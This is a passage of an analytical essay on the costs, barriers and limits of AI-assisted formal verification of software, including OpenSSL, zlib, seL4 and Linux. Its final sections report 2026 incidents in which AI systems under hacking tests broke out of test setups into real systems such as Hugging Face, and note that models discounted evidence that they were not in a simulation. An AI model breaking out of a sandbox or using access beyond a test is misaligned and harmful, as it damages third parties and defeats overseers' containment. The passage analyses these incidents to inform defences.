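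Experts don't expect the law to solve the problem alone. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US specialists about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures and found only limited optimism.

Attackers may persuade developers to verify their software sooner than courts do. Anthropic writes that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software, so the standard defences are no longer enough. In the example, the original $2.0 million proof pays for itself once it lowers the chance of a breach by 6.7 percentage points, even with no new liability. If AI-driven attacks raised that chance to 15% for the unverified product and 2% for the verified one, the proof would be worth $3.9 million to the company. Keles also expects the growing risk of attacks to make verification more valuable. Its value could rise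 less than in this example, though, since developers can use the same AI to find and fix their bugs first.

Some vendors will feel little of this pressure. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* lists industrial control systems and the software used by small banks and hospitals as products whose makers lack proper incentives to secure them. The essay proposes that charities pay for the work, starting with a fellowship to train many more experts in formal methods.

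On a more optimistic view, none of these incentives is needed. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one person's work with a fleet of AI agents and concludes that verification at AI speed is "not only economical but essential to productivity". Without a proof checker, people have to find the errors in far more code than they can read. This fits the estimate that proofs might cost less than careful review for a large code migration. But the author is a specialist in formal methods and doesn't claim that other people would get the same results. An ordinary team would also have to learn to write specifications. And many teams now release AI-written code without reviewing it carefully, which costs less than either proofs or careful review.

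### Barriers that cheap proofs leave standing

Proving anything about a program requires a mathematical definition of its programming language. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of COBOL, an old language that banks and governments still depend on. Each vendor added its own extensions, so each version needs a separate definition. Researchers who tried to write one in the 1990s said it applied to only 40% of COBOL.

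Popular languages have the opposite problem. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* describes dozens of incompatible definitions of C and proof tools that can't use one another's results. A company with one proof about its C code and another about its operating system might be unable to combine them into a theorem about the whole product. Galois sells formal methods, so it would benefit from the shared foundations it calls for, but the complaint is fair. One way around the problem is to verify the compiled program, as Claude did with the 123 libraries. AI agents could also do much of the translation between tools, though each translation would need a proof.

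Programs that run several tasks at once are harder to verify because researchers have lacked good ways even to specify what these programs should do. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives this as the reason seL4's multi-core version has no proof. This may be changing, since the agents that verified the teaching system xv6 used a logic designed for such programs.

Nobody has to use verified code once it exists. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for secure web connections, but OpenSSL remained far more popular. Applications call miTLS in a completely different way from OpenSSL, so developers would have had to rewrite them to switch. Even HACL*, which Firefox adopted, met resistance because its generated code didn't follow the browser's style conventions. AI could do much of this rewriting, but it will have less effect on a water company that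 hesitates to install even urgent security fixes, or on volunteer maintainers who don't want to look after proofs they can't read.

Free software also raises the question of who should pay for verification. Suppose 1,000 companies would each gain $10,000 from a verified OpenSSL, and the proof costs $220,000, as Theorem forecast. The total gain would be $10 million, but no company would gain enough to pay for the proof on its own. Any 22 of them could cover the cost together, but each would prefer that others paid. A charity, a government or a very large user could fund the whole proof, and more of them could afford to if it cost less.

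Kleppmann suspects that habit will soon limit the use of verification more than technology does, because engineers learned long ago that proofs were impractical. This habit may already be changing. In November 2026, Keles listed the creator of Claude Code and the leaders of several other coding-tool teams among the people talking about formal verification.

### What experts and forecasters expected

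Experts who rank safety research tend to put formal verification fairly high but not at the top. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a field-wide research agenda, ranks it ninth in importance. The agenda's reasoning is that people can't fully monitor what AI agents do, and that a proof removes a whole class of weaknesses instead of one bug at a time. It also warns that proofs can't remove every risk.

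A year earlier, the *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 specialists to score areas of AI safety and security research for importance and tractability. It multiplied the two average scores, for a maximum of 25. Monitoring AI agents scored 19.7 and testing models' hacking abilities scored 19.1. Six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. The specialists thought practical security engineering, such as managing the keys that protect a model's weights, was important but hard for small projects to advance. Some averages come from only four people, so small differences between them mean little.

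Under this scoring, easier proofs could raise an area's rank even if its importance score stayed the same. An area that scored 5 for importance and 2 for tractability would get 10 points. If AI raised its tractability to 4, it would get 20 and overtake agent monitoring.

Forecasts of what AI could verify have aged quickly. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* turned the square growth seen in seL4's proofs into a formula:

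person-years = 20 × (lines of code / 10,000)² / AI speed-up

It judged a speed-up of 3 to 10 times most plausible over the next few years, and advised ordinary projects to stay well below 500,000 lines. OpenSSL's 200,000 lines would take 800 person-years by that formula, even with a tenfold speed-up. Theorem forecasts that its OpenSSL proof will cost $220,000, which would pay for less than two person-years at the seL4 team's labour cost. Theorem hasn't yet produced the proof, which would show only that OpenSSL doesn't crash, but the size of the gap suggests that the formula is far too pessimistic for such proofs.

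The essay also listed the compression library zlib as a candidate for a "major, sustained" effort. For zlib's 55,000 lines, the formula gives about 60 person-years, assuming a tenfold speed-up. Claude has since proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard, in a project that took weeks. That version may be much smaller than the full library, but its size is very unlikely to explain the gap between weeks and 60 person-years.

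Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would write proofs without expert guidance within a few years. Google's agents did so for Signal within a year.

Verifying the whole Linux kernel is still far off. Linux has about 40 million lines, and if a kernel of 10,000 lines takes 8 person-years, the square rule gives 128 million person-years. AI that cut this by a factor of 10,000 would still leave 12,800 person-years. The true figure should be much lower, because Linux divides into parts better than a microkernel does. However, the agents' best result on an operating system so far is on xv6, which is much smaller than Linux.

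### What proved infrastructure would protect

The best strategic argument for accepting the tax is that proofs could stop a rival from stealing a careful developer's model, and with it the developer's lead. If the rival in the race above copied the model on day 303, it could start level 4 at once and finish on day 403, 73 days before the careful developer would finish even with a low tax. A developer that can't protect its model's weights has no lead to use for safety work. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* includes formal methods among the ways to secure the most sensitive components of the buildings where models run.

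Proofs can also limit the damage a misbehaving model does. Keystone, one of the cybersecurity projects ARIA funds, aims to verify the software that serves a language model's answers. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that this software often handles several customers' queries on the same chip, so a fault could expose one customer's data to another or cut off thousands of businesses at once. Serving software is large and changes often, but its main job has an unusually clear specification. A transformer computes each next token as a mathematical function of its weights and the tokens before it, and the software should return that function's output, allowing for rounding.

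That specification doesn't cover whether the answer is good. If the weights encode a tendency to deceive users, serving software that has been proved correct will still pass the deceptive answers on unchanged. *Formal Verification is Overrated* calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about", and nobody has shown otherwise for frontier models.

The incidents of 2026 show what proofs could prevent and what they would miss. Tech Policy Press' *ai systems are getting more powerful* describes how a system using OpenAI's models found a security loophole during a test of its hacking skills and used it to get into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked it to the test. If the loophole was a bug in code that somebody could have verified, a proof might have stopped the attack. One company would then have paid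 for the proof, while another would have avoided the loss.

Anthropic's test incidents that year had a different cause. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into real systems because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. A proof of the sandbox's code would not have covered this, because such a proof normally shows that the sandbox enforces whatever settings it receives, and here the settings were wrong. Anthropic could also have proved that no test machine could reach an outside address under the settings in use, but someone would have had to think of including those settings in the specification, and Anthropic would have had to check them again before every test.

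The models had been told they were in a simulation, and Anthropic found that they discounted evidence that they weren't. A better sandbox would have kept them from affecting anyone else's computers, but it wouldn't have made them less reckless. This limit matters most for the work that could bring the safety tax to its peak. A model that helps build its successor needs permission to change the training code, and a formally verified permission system will allow bad changes as well as good ones.
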